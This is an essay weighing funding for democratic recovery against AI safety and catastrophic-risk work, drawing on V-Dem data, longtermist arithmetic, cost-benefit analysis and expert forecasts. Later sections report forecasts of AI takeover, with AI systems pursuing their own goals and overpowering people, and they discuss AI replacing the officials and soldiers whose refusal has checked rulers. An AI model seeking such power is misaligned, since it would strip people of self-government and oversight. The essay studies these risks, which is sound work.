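Of the 204 declines in democracy that ended between 1900 and 2022, 98 (48%) became turnarounds. Since the mid-1990s, the share has been about 70% (32 of 46). The published version of the paper, as quoted in Jezebel's *Study*, has slightly higher figures of 52% overall and 73% for the last 30 years.

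Nord and colleagues also report that 93% of turnarounds restored or improved a country's earlier level of democracy. That figure excludes countries that didn't turn around. Of all 204 completed falls, 45% were followed by a full recovery.

The 70% for recent decades is probably too optimistic as well, because countries that recover quickly are counted sooner than those that don't. The figure excludes another 40 countries that were still declining in 2022 or had stopped too recently to classify. If none of them ever recovered, the recent share would drop to 37%.

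In an average turnaround, the score fell by 0.24 over 2.9 years, stayed near the bottom for 2.4 years, and then rose by 0.27 over 3.7 years. Countries took about twice as long to recover as they did to decline, mostly because of the time they spent near the bottom.

These averages include autocracies that became harsher and then relaxed, but a donor worried about the United States would want figures for democracies alone. In a January 2025 policy brief, V-Dem reports 49 cases since 1994 in which a democracy began to decline and the outcome is known. In 41 of them democracy broke down, meaning the country became an autocracy. Democracy later returned in 54% of those 41 cases. If the eight cases without a breakdown are included, democracy survived or came back fairly soon in about three in five.

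Democracies that start to decline usually fail, which supports the critics' sense of urgency. But these failures are temporary more often than the word "irreversible" implies.

The brief's findings on timing come closest to the irreversibility argument. Countries that reversed their decline usually did so within four to six years, or about one electoral cycle. With the possible exception of Bolivia, V-Dem found no democracy that broke down and regained its earlier level after more than ten years of decline. The brief calls reversal after that point "close to impossible".

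That's too strong if it means that democracy never returns, because the statistics leave out recoveries that come too late for the five-year rule. Nord and colleagues count Chile under Augusto Pinochet as a durable autocracy, not a turnaround, since his dictatorship lasted 17 years. Yet Chile is now a liberal democracy, the highest of V-Dem's four categories. Argentina's last military dictatorship, which ended in 1983, misses the cutoff by a single year.

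### Whether recoveries last

In their reply to this research, Bianchi and colleagues object that a "democratic" turnaround needn't involve a democracy. Nord and colleagues found 68 turnarounds in which a country ended close to its original score, and in 36 of them the country was below 0.5 on the index both before and after. The count also combines very different events, such as the end of the German occupation of the Netherlands, Argentina's return to elections after a coup, and South Korea's resistance to an overreaching president.

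Their main objection is that recent recoveries have rarely lasted. Of the countries that returned to democracy before 1994, 82% kept their new level of democracy for five years. After 1994, only Mali and Malawi did, and both had stopped being democracies by the sixth year.

The article lists 21 cases after 1994 but reports two of them as 10.5%, which would be correct for 19 cases. Five of the 21 recoveries ended in 2022, the last year of the data, so it was too early to tell whether they would last. Even if all five did, only a third of the 21 would have lasted, so the contrast with the earlier period would remain.

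The test is strict, however. A country fails if its score drops by more than 0.05 within five years, half the drop Nord and colleagues require to call a decline autocratization. A country could slip from 0.80 to 0.74 and fail while remaining a solid democracy, so the finding that "nearly 90 percent" of recoveries didn't last doesn't mean that nearly 90% ended in another dictatorship.

| | Nord and colleagues | Bianchi and colleagues |
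|---|---|---|
| Countries included | All with a large decline, including autocracies | Those that returned to democracy |
| What counts as success | A rise of at least 0.10, starting within five years | Keeping the regained level of democracy |
| How long it must last | No minimum after the rise ends | Five years without a drop of more than 0.05 |
| Result | 48% of completed declines; 70% since the mid-1990s | 82% before 1994; about 10% since |

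The two results are compatible, because the first concerns whether countries recover and the second whether the recovery lasts. Events since then give the pessimists some support. In January 2025 V-Dem cited Zambia and the Maldives as recent recoveries, and the United States as a democracy that had avoided breakdown. In the 2026 report, Nord and colleagues class Zambia as an autocracy again, though close to the dividing line. The Maldives' recovery has ended in a new decline, and the United States has had the steepest one-year fall in its history.

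The 2026 report counts ten recoveries in progress and 44 countries in decline. Twenty of the 44 had recently become more democratic before falling back. Fourteen of those 20 were democracies at some point, and only four still are. Some countries have recovered quickly, however. Mauritius, for decades one of Africa's most stable democracies, became an autocracy in 2023, changed its government at the 2024 election, and was a democracy again in 2025.

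Besides the loyalists left behind in courts and ministries, Bianchi and colleagues give two reasons why recoveries are fragile. First, new leaders often like the powers they inherit. Zambia's Hakainde Hichilema, whom the previous government had jailed on false treason charges, won the 2021 election and made it legal to criticize the president. His government has since prevented opposition parties from organizing and brought in an intrusive cybercrime law. Second, the outside world helps less than it did. Western governments have lost interest in promoting democracy, while China, Russia and others offer money without asking for elections. The article came out just as the American aid cuts of 2025 were taking effect, so outside support has probably fallen further since.

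Relapses complicate both sides' arguments. If a country's democracy fails, recovers and fails again, the first failure wasn't irreversible. But a donor who hopes to protect a democracy once and then move on to other causes will probably be disappointed, since the benefits of prevention may fade as quickly as those of repair.

### Poland, Brazil and Hungary

In Poland, PiS governed for eight years without destroying democracy altogether. A broad coalition under Donald Tusk won the 2023 election and began repairs at once. On V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which adds checks by courts and legislatures to the electoral measure, Poland gained 0.228 between 2022 and 2025. This is a large improvement, but Nord and colleagues note that Poland is still below its 2015 level.

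The courts are a large part of the reason. Tusk's government passed two bills to overhaul the Constitutional Tribunal, and President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, tried to stop them with his veto and the Tribunal itself. Tusk's supporters hoped to replace Duda with a friendlier president in June 2025, but the PiS-backed Karol Nawrocki narrowly won. Poland fits the irreversibility argument's account of how captured institutions defend themselves, but not its conclusion, because most of what PiS damaged has been improving anyway.

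Brazil had less to repair because Jair Bolsonaro, president from 2019, served only one term and never gained control of the highest courts. He did attack the press and the courts and put hundreds of military men into senior government jobs. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva beat him in 2022 with the support of nine parties. Bolsonaro's supporters then stormed government buildings in the capital. The courts barred Bolsonaro from office and later convicted him of attempting a coup, and he began his prison sentence in November 2025. Brazil's score rose by 0.164 over three years.

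Bianchi and colleagues, writing before the conviction, were less impressed. They thought prosecuting officers and officials had worsened relations with the army and done little to heal the country's divisions. Many Brazilians still believe the 2022 election was rigged, and even a fairly quick conviction can't do much to change their minds.

Hungary is a much harder case, because Viktor Orbán governed for 16 years after returning to power in 2010. *The Price of American Authoritarianism*, a Foreign Affairs essay by Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt (2026), describes what happened to Origo, the country's most-read news website. Orbán's government used its control over licences and contracts to persuade Origo's owner to fire the editor and later sell the site. A company with ties to Orbán bought it with money from friendly banks, and critical coverage of the government stopped. Orbán loyalists came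 to own more than 500 news outlets. At the end of 2025, Nord and colleagues still classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy, a country that holds multiparty elections but doesn't meet the standards of a democracy.

In April 2026 Hungarians voted Orbán out anyway. Péter Magyar, a former insider in Orbán's party, led the new Tisza party to more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament. The vote came well after V-Dem's ten-year mark, under a government that controlled most of the media.

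Magyar's election win isn't yet a recovery, and V-Dem hasn't published scores for 2026. But he has a two-thirds majority, which Tusk lacks, and can use it to change Hungary's constitution, as Orbán did when his own majority wrote a new one in 2011. Magyar can therefore remove obstacles that would have taken Tusk years to get around, though he could also keep Orbán's powers for himself, as Hichilema did with his predecessor's. If Hungary returns to its 2010 level within a few years, it will be the clearest exception to the ten-year rule.

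### How endangered American democracy is

Many of the critics' arguments assume that the United States is close to losing its democracy, and the case for alarm is strong. In the 2026 report, Nord and colleagues put the country at 0.57 on the Liberal Democracy Index in 2025, down from 0.79 in 2023. Nearly all of that drop came in the first year of Donald Trump's second term. That year's fall was the largest in data going back to 1789 and returned the country to its 1965 level. Orbán took more than four years to do comparable damage in Hungary, and Narendra Modi took about a decade in India.

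Congress accounts for much of the drop. The score for checks by the legislature fell from 0.86 in 2024 to 0.61 in 2025, because Congress let the administration cancel spending Congress had approved and rarely investigated its actions. The score for freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73.

Levitsky and colleagues go further, arguing that in 2025 the United States became a case of competitive authoritarianism, a system in which parties still compete in elections but the government routinely abuses its power to punish critics and give itself an unfair advantage. They point to investigations of Trump's opponents, lawsuits against newspapers, and threats to universities and law firms. They especially worry about people who retreat out of fear. Top large law firms represented the plaintiffs in about 75% of lawsuits against Trump's executive orders in his first term, but in only 15%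 in 2025.

That figure weakens the argument that lawsuits against the administration aren't neglected. There may well be enough lawyers willing to sue, but many of those with the most staff and money have stopped taking these cases.

There are several reasons to doubt the more extreme versions of the alarm:

- The two assessments disagree about whether the country is still a democracy. V-Dem no longer rates it as a liberal democracy but still counts it as an electoral one.
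- V-Dem's scores are partly expert opinion, and experts who dislike a government or read alarming news about it every day may mark it too harshly.
- The courts have held up better than Congress. Their score slipped only from 0.90 to 0.84. Four federal judges ruled against Trump's orders targeting law firms, and the Supreme Court struck down some of his tariffs, although he then imposed new ones under a different law.
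- Predictions of a worldwide collapse have run ahead of the numbers before. The political scientist Daniel Treisman pointed out in 2023 that the share of countries that are democracies was close to its all-time high.

However, V-Dem's experts rate elections only in years when they take place, so the scores for 2025 still reflect the free and fair election of 2024 and would not show any later damage to the electoral system. This is why Nord and colleagues called the 2026 midterms decisive.

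Before the November 2026 elections, Levitsky and colleagues warned that even modest manipulation could decide a close election, and that continued Republican control of every branch would make authoritarian rule more likely to become entrenched. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by margins too wide for modest manipulation to matter, and when they take control in January 2027, Republicans will no longer hold both the presidency and Congress.

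The part of the V-Dem score that fell furthest is also the part that an election can restore fastest. A Democratic Congress can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and withhold funding. It can't easily rehire the more than 300,000 people who left the federal workforce in 2025, or make the president obey a court. According to the V-Dem brief, past research also found that legislatures can do little to stop a decline once it has started. But the midterms, an early test, showed that voters could still remove people from power. That result is hard to reconcile with the forum essay that put the chance of authoritarian collapse or civil conflict within ten years at 60%.

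### What reverses a decline

Levitsky and colleagues argue that competitive authoritarianism is inherently reversible because the opposition can still compete, though on unfair terms. In India, Indira Gandhi's government arrested more than 110,000 critics during the emergency of 1975–77, but she lost the election that followed. Malaysia's ruling coalition controlled nearly all traditional media and gerrymandered electoral districts, but lost in 2018 after more than half a century in power. Mass protests defeated rulers who tried to steal elections in Serbia in 2000 and Ukraine in 2004.

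They think the American opposition has unusual advantages. The courts are more independent than in any other country of this type, state governors have real power, and the army is professional. Businesses, universities, churches and foundations have far more money than their counterparts in Hungary or Turkey. The government's opponents are united in one large party, whereas Orbán's were divided in 2014 and 2018. Trump's approval had also remained in the low 40s when they wrote, while leaders who entrenched themselves, such as Vladimir Putin and El Salvador's Nayib Bukele, had ratings above 80%.

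For this reason they see demobilization as a greater danger than repression. If candidates don't run, lawyers stop suing and donors withdraw because they think the fight is already lost, they make defeat more likely. The essay recommends using elections, courts and street protests together, since none is likely to be enough alone.

The V-Dem brief reaches similar conclusions from its wider set of cases. Broad opposition coalitions, independent courts and sustained protests helped in many recoveries, and they worked best early. Protests sometimes provoked more repression. Attempts to remove a leader by irregular means were the most likely to end in the breakdown of democracy.

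Neither source can separate causes from symptoms very well. Countries with strong courts and united oppositions were probably in better shape to begin with, so some might have recovered whatever their opposition did. The advice is plausible, but it isn't strong evidence that a donor could produce a recovery by funding more of the same things.

Levitsky and colleagues don't expect a clean recovery for the United States either. Unless the Republican Party changes radically, their most optimistic scenario for the next ten years is a country that alternates between dysfunctional democracy and unstable authoritarianism, depending on who wins elections. Bianchi and colleagues found a similar pattern elsewhere. So a good election result in 2026 or 2028 shouldn't persuade donors that the danger has passed.

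### Slow and costly, or impossible

Proponents of the irreversibility argument often shift between claiming that democratic institutions are slow and costly to rebuild and claiming that they can't be rebuilt at all. A donor who accepts only the first claim has a reason to favour prevention. The second would put the loss of democracy in the same class as permanent catastrophes.

The evidence supports the first claim fairly well. Countries took about twice as long to recover as to decline, most of the recent recoveries slipped within five years, and Poland is still fighting over its courts. Courts seem to recover more slowly than the press. Among the 18 countries that were becoming more democratic in 2025, Nord and colleagues found that media censorship had eased in 11 and high courts had become more independent in eight. The gap is small, and the courts in some of those countries may have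 had little damage to recover from.

It is less clear how much money prevention would save. These studies measure time and index scores rather than money, so they can't show whether repair costs twice as much as prevention or 50 times as much. They also don't count what people lose during the decline and recovery. If that takes nine years, some people will go to prison or die before the country's score returns to normal, and a donor may reasonably care more about that than about the cost of rebuilding a court.

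The second claim is wrong as a general rule. Democracy has returned after coups, foreign occupations, 17 years of Pinochet, and half a century of one-party dominance in Malaysia. Hungary may be next. But by V-Dem's count, democracy broke down and hasn't returned in about two in five of the recent cases with a known outcome. Some autocracies last for generations, as in North Korea, which one family has ruled since the 1940s, and it makes little difference to the people living there whether the loss is technically permanent.

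I think critics should drop the word "irreversible", because the evidence contradicts it, and say that a democracy in decline has a substantial chance of being lost for decades. This claim is still serious, and it is consistent with the evidence.

### If rulers come to need fewer people

The critics also make an argument that past data can't settle. Every recovery in V-Dem's records happened in a world where rulers needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, police, clerks, judges, tax collectors and the workers who kept the economy going. When enough of these people refused, rulers risked losing power.

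This kind of refusal occurred in several of the cases above. Mass resignations helped bring down Sri Lanka's president in 2022. Bolivia's army forced Evo Morales to resign in 2019 after a disputed election. In Brazil, the heads of the army and air force refused to join Bolsonaro's attempt to stay in power. Even ordinary election defeats depend on the possibility of refusal, because a losing president has to wonder whether anyone would follow orders to ignore the result.

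If AI could do much of this work, a ruler might no longer have to worry about people refusing to do it. The rate at which democracies recovered in the past would then be a poor guide to the future.

The argument has weak points. Rulers would still depend on the people who built and maintained the systems, and those people could refuse too. Governments have also been slow to replace staff with software, even when they wanted to. And a ruler who needed fewer people couldn't necessarily ignore everyone, since there would still be other countries and rival politicians. The argument is a reason to trust the historical figures less, but it doesn't show how much lower the chance of recovery would be.

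V-Dem dates the current American decline from 2024. Successful turnarounds take an average of nine years from start to finish, so on that path the country would return to its earlier level of democracy in about 2033. A donor who expects AI to replace large numbers of soldiers and officials before then can't assume that the second half of the recovery would go as it has in the past.

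## The argument that catastrophic risk comes first

Defenders of risk-focused donors can accept that a failed democracy may stay lost for decades and still put catastrophe first. In its simplest form, their argument goes:

1. If humanity dies out, every court, parliament and newspaper goes with it, and nobody is left to rebuild them.
2. If a democracy fails, most of its people survive, and they or their children may restore it, as many countries have done.
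3. Preventing extinction therefore protects everything that democracy work protects, and much more besides.
4. AI, engineered diseases and nuclear weapons could plausibly cause a disaster on this scale, and few people work on preventing one.

This comparison of two outcomes is hard to dispute, but it leaves out how likely each outcome is and how much a donor can do about it. A large enough asteroid would also end every institution on Earth, yet almost nobody wants to spend most philanthropic money on asteroid defence, because the chance of such an impact this century is around one in a million. Tobias Häberli objects to putting democracy first because other good work depends on many things besides democracy, and the same objection applies to putting catastrophic risk first.

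The argument works for extinction, but many of the disasters these donors worry about would leave survivors who could hold elections again. Those who put catastrophic risk in general ahead of democracy therefore need a further reason. Longtermists point to the value of all the future generations that a permanent disaster would prevent. Others think the deaths of people now alive are reason enough.

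### Counting future generations

Longtermism is the view that affecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Nick Bostrom gave its best-known argument about extinction in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), which relies on a simple formula:

*value gained = cut in the probability of existential catastrophe × value of the future that the catastrophe would destroy*

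If a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10^16 future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (one in 100 million) would then save 100 million lives in expectation, more than most charities could save with any budget.

Bostrom's larger estimate, which allows for settling space and running minds on computers, is 10^52 lives. He wrote that even if this figure had only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10^20 lives. In the forum post *help me understand this expected value calculation*, a reader couldn't reproduce that result. Multiplying the numbers gives 10^30, so Bostrom's figure was too low by a factor of ten billion. The mistake doesn't change his conclusion, because with a future this large,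 almost any cut in risk is worth more than almost anything else.

Bostrom wrote that for people who want to maximize total wellbeing, minimizing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" (quoted in MacAskill and Assadi, 2026, *Beyond existential risk*).

Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked at Bostrom's institute, made the case to a wider audience in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. AI accounts for most of this, at one in ten, followed by engineered pandemics at one in 30. He puts nuclear war at only one in 1,000, because he thinks humanity would probably recover from it. He also argues that we live in an unusually dangerous period, which began with nuclear weapons. If people get through the next few centuries, he thinks they could make themselves safe for a very long time.

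Since a permanent dictatorship can also count as an existential catastrophe, the longtermist argument doesn't automatically favour AI safety over democracy work. In Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi go further. They think Bostrom's rule depends on an assumption they call Dichotomy, that possible futures fall into two clusters, one very good and the other close to worthless. If that's true, only the chance of ending up in the good cluster matters. But people might survive and still get a future much worse than it could have been, because the wrong values, institutions or distribution of power became locked in.

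Suppose, for illustration, that a free future is worth 100, an unfree one 20 and extinction zero. Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to the free future gains 1, and moving it from the unfree future to the free one gains 0.8. These gains are close enough that a donor would choose whichever shift is cheaper. But the comparison supports funding democracy work only if that work affects which future becomes permanent, because longtermists give very little weight to a bad decade that ends in recovery.

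### Counting only people alive today

Many people don't think that failing to create future generations is a terrible loss. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley set out to justify spending on catastrophe prevention without assuming that it is. They also think the longtermist argument "overshoots", because a government that fully accepted it would cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would vote it out.

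Their alternative is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the method that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and the calculation runs as follows:

1. **Risk over a century.** They take Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, which they assume would kill five billion people. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%.
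2. **Risk over a decade.** If the risk is the same in every decade, that works out at 1.85%.
3. **Risk to one person.** At least five of the world's nine billion people would die, so an average American has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
4. **Cost.** A package of programmes to reduce these dangers would cost less than $400 billion over the decade.
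5. **Lives saved.** They expect the package to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Multiplying that by 5/9 and by 330 million Americans gives about 181,500 American lives.
6. **Value of a life.** Agencies work this out from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, and $7 million was the bottom of its range.
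7. **Benefit.** At $7 million each, 181,500 lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years brings this down to $646 billion.

So the package is worth at least $246 billion more than it costs, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions cautious. They think the package is more likely to cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that reduction, the $11.8 million figure and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

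The fifth step matters most and has the least support. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000. They don't derive that figure, 0.1 points, from any data. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even at about one in 1,600, so it would not be worth its cost if the true effect were half what they suggest. Their preferred figures leave much more room for error.

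Of the $320 billion package that Shulman and Thornley itemize, about $300 billion is for pandemics, including vaccines, protective equipment and a network to look for new pathogens in wastewater. AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion over the decade, only 3% of the package. Even so, the calculation supports a large increase in AI funding, because up to $1 billion a year is several times what donors were spending on technical AI safety in 2025.

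Passing a government's cost-benefit test doesn't make the package a good gift, because a government can fund everything that is worth more than it costs, while a donor with a limited budget wants the best use of it. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least five million expected lives worldwide, so at $400 billion the package costs about $80,000 per life. The charities that GiveWell recommends save lives for several thousand dollars each. A donor would therefore want only the best parts of the package, which might include AI work. If $10 billion of AI work achieved the 0.1-point cut by itself, it would save lives for $2,000 each.

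Shulman and Thornley also think private donors could push governments to fund risk reduction. Each person gains only a little from a safer world, so few have a reason to campaign for it, but donors could fund that work. A $50 million campaign that won $10 billion of useful public spending would be a very good use of a donor's money.

### How soon the danger may come

The cost-benefit calculation spreads the risk evenly over a century, but many people who work on AI safety now think a large part of it falls in the next few years. They argue that strengthening democratic institutions would take too long to help. Successful democratic recoveries have taken nine years on average from the start of the decline, and training election officials or rebuilding local newspapers is slow too. If dangerous AI arrives in 2028, institutions that will be stronger in 2035 come too late. They also argue that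 democracy work can be put off until after AI safety work, because people who survive the next few years can still repair their courts.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, is the most prominent person to make such a forecast recently. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. By September he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, and he has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

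In November 2026 Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes his explanation that in a takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and people who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen facing the American military. He thinks many people would probably die. Even if they didn't, he said, it would be "the end of human sovereignty and self-determination", so no democracy would survive it in any meaningful sense.

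A week later he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year alone at about 10%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year unless the industry slows down. He was speaking for himself, not for the board.

Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026) quotes another high figure from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, and Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) quotes one from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. The low estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which reports the views of an expert panel and the median forecast of four leading AI models.

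| Forecaster | Date | Event | Chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | about 10%; significantly more if developers race | Constantin |
| | November 2026 | AI takeover within three years, at full speed | about 50% | Wells |
| Buck Shlegeris | November 2026 | Misaligned AI ends normal life within a year, through death, enslavement or side effects such as war | maybe 20% | Wennerberg |
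| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills everyone within ten years | over 10% | Harford |
| Four AI models | September 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 0.01% within a year; 0.47% by 2030; 6% by 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | Much the same | 0.3% by 2030; 2% by 2050; 5% by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |

Christiano's figure for the next year is a thousand times the AI models' figure. Some of the gap arises because the two figures are for different events, and AI could take over without killing a tenth of humanity. But that can't explain a factor of a thousand, because Christiano thinks many deaths are likely.

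The dates of the forecasts explain a little more. The panel's and the models' forecasts came before a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, on the pace of research inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

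Mowshowitz (2026), who also worries about AI, disagrees. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he thinks the automated researcher has slightly less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027. He warns against plans that assume the crucial events will happen that year, with no fallback if they don't.

More thorough sceptics reject the argument entirely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming independent agents. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. But a story can benefit the industry and still be true, and several of the people warning of extinction want the industry to stop what it is doing.

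People who expect superintelligence soon believe that AI will automate AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and that those systems will transform the world almost at once. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction of each prediction from its speed. Recent progress makes the direction hard to deny. Christiano cites hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. How fast such abilities will change the physical world is still much less certain.

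### What short timelines do to slow work

Slow work keeps some of its value even at Christiano's 50% estimate. If a takeover has a 50% chance of happening before a democracy project produces results, the project loses half its expected value. If the chance is 10%, it loses a tenth, and at the expert panel's estimate of 0.3% by 2030, the loss is negligible. Losing half is serious, but donors who compare causes often expect their value to differ by a factor of ten or more. Short timelines therefore settle the choice only if the two causes were already close in value or if disaster is nearly certain.

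Short timelines also count against slow work on AI. A donor who expects an AI takeover by 2029 shouldn't pay for five-year doctorates in AI safety, and might prefer a lawsuit or a campaign that could show results before the 2028 election. Christiano and Lifland and colleagues most want companies to slow down or pause, and they look to governments to help make that happen. So the urgent work is partly political, though it is AI governance and not democracy work.

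A better argument for funding AI safety first is that it can't wait, but critics can say the same about democracy. If a government entrenches itself in 2027, donors who planned to fund democracy groups in 2030 may find that those groups no longer exist.

### Whether humanity would survive the next danger

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has developed detailed objections to the longtermist version of the argument. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that saving humanity this century leads to a vast future only if humanity also survives later centuries.

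Suppose the risk of extinction is one in six this century, as Ord estimates, and stays at one in six in every later century. Humanity then survives five more centuries on average. If donors removed this century's risk completely, the average would rise to six. If they removed a tenth of it, the average would rise by a tenth of a century.

More generally, if *v* is the value of one century and donors remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk, they gain *f* × *v*, whatever the level of risk. Higher risk means there is more to remove, but it also shortens the future that donors save, and the two effects cancel. Under these assumptions, a more dangerous world is not a reason to spend more on existential risk, though people who think the world is very dangerous usually treat it as one.

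The standard reply is Ord's claim that the danger is temporary. If the risk falls to one in 10,000 per century after this one, removing a tenth of today's risk gains about 167 centuries instead of a tenth of a century. Defenders suggest that the risk will fall because people will grow wiser, or because they will settle other planets and no single disaster could reach everyone. Some think a well-designed superintelligence would protect humanity from all other dangers.

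Thorstad answers that the fall in risk has to be enormous and lasting. To have even a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk below about one in two million per century. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids much better than from a hostile AI that could follow them there. The astronomical figures depend on the risk falling, and nobody has much evidence on whether it will. Keeping such risks low for thousands of years would presumably require good institutions, so donors who rely on the risk falling have some reason to care about institutions too.

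The objection defeats the claim that existential risk outweighs everything else, but a century of human life is still an enormous gain. It doesn't affect Shulman and Thornley's argument, because they count only deaths this decade.

### How thin the evidence is

Thorstad's other main complaint is that people have exaggerated the risks. On his blog he has examined several of the best-known estimates and found that they rest on little more than their authors' judgment. Ord's 10% for AI, for example, comes from multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI within the century by a 20% chance that it ends in existential catastrophe, and the 20% is not based on any data set. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad also questions whether self-improving AI would lead to explosive growth, since good ideas tend to get harder to find and progress runs into bottlenecks.

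Others made the complaint more bluntly after Hubinger's statement in September. Harford compares giving such figures to making up a number. Shendruk (2026) argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the percentages make claims that no data support look scientific.

The forecasters' record partly supports the critics. In August 2026, the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues put the chance below 4% that AI would speed up progress by November as much as they now think it did. Shulman and Thornley mention that machine-learning researchers in one survey gave implausibly different answers to slightly different questions. But the August forecast erred toward too little alarm, and that error weakens Thorstad's doubts about AI accelerating AI research. Progress has sped up so far, though the bottlenecks he describes could still appear.

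The thin evidence also doesn't show that the risk is low. The expert panel's estimate of 0.3% by 2030 is a judgment too, and even a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity means about 2.5 million expected deaths, roughly as many as malaria will cause over the same years.

Putting the panel's figures into Shulman and Thornley's method roughly tests whether their AI spending is still justified on a sceptical estimate. If a catastrophe would kill only a tenth of Americans, and the $7 million value of a life and the 7% discount rate stay the same, spending $10 billion on AI safety and governance would be justified if it cut the risk by about 0.009 percentage points. That is around 3% of the panel's estimate of the risk by 2030. A cut of that size seems achievable, though again nobody can show that it is.

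The evidence is better for pandemics. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century, which implies a 1% chance each year. Cutting that chance by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than Shulman and Thornley's pandemic programmes cost. A donor who distrusts all forecasts of unprecedented events can still accept this part of their case.

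The most serious gap is the lack of evidence about what the money achieves. Donors debate whether the risk of catastrophe is 1% or 20%, but a high risk is a poor cause to fund if nobody can reduce it. There is even less evidence about how much a given AI safety grant lowers the risk than about the size of the risk itself.

### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Bostrom has himself written about another problem with his arithmetic. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with an enormous reward. However unlikely you think that is, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Most people conclude that something is wrong with judging the offer by multiplying the reward by its probability. Critics make the same objection to multiplying 10^52 lives by a billionth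 of a billionth of a percentage point.

Defenders often reply that a 10% risk from AI isn't tiny. That's true, but the value of a donation depends on how much it reduces the risk, and that reduction may well be tiny. If $400 billion cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and every dollar does equally well, a gift of $100 million has a one in four million chance of preventing a catastrophe.

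But people often act on small chances like this. They vote although one vote almost never decides an election, and they wear seat belts on trips that will almost certainly be safe. Democracy donors also act on small chances, since any single grant is very unlikely to save a democracy. With five billion lives at stake, the $100 million gift saves 1,250 lives in expectation, a figure that a donor can compare with other uses of the money. The expected value overwhelms those other uses only when the calculation includes future lives in numbers like 10^52. A donor who won't base every decision on such numbers can still give to AI safety for the sake of people alive now.

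### Why the next dollar may belong elsewhere

Preventing catastrophe could be the more important cause without warranting every additional dollar. Shulman and Thornley themselves argue that extra spending to prevent it runs into "steeply diminishing returns".

They give two reasons why later spending achieves less. Donors fund the best projects first, so later money goes to worse ones. Projects also reduce one another's value. In their example, an engineered disease has a 10% chance of spreading beyond 1,000 people, and if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and better detection would halve the second. Either one alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point. Once donors have paid for one, the other would cut it by only a quarter of a point for the same money.

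Shulman and Thornley estimate that less than $100 million a year is spent on catastrophic risk from AI. Coefficient's technical AI safety team alone gave out more than that in 2025. At Nan Ransohoff's rate of 10% a year, the new fortunes would provide about $60 billion annually, enough to cover Shulman and Thornley's ten-year budget for AI in two months. Donors who spent more than that budget would be funding projects that Shulman and Thornley never costed, and would need a separate reason to think those projects better than the best unfunded work on democracy.

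## How weak democratic institutions could raise the danger from AI

Some supporters of democracy work think donors don't have to choose between the two causes. They argue that weak institutions make an AI catastrophe more likely, so even a donor who cares only about preventing catastrophe should want working courts and legislatures.

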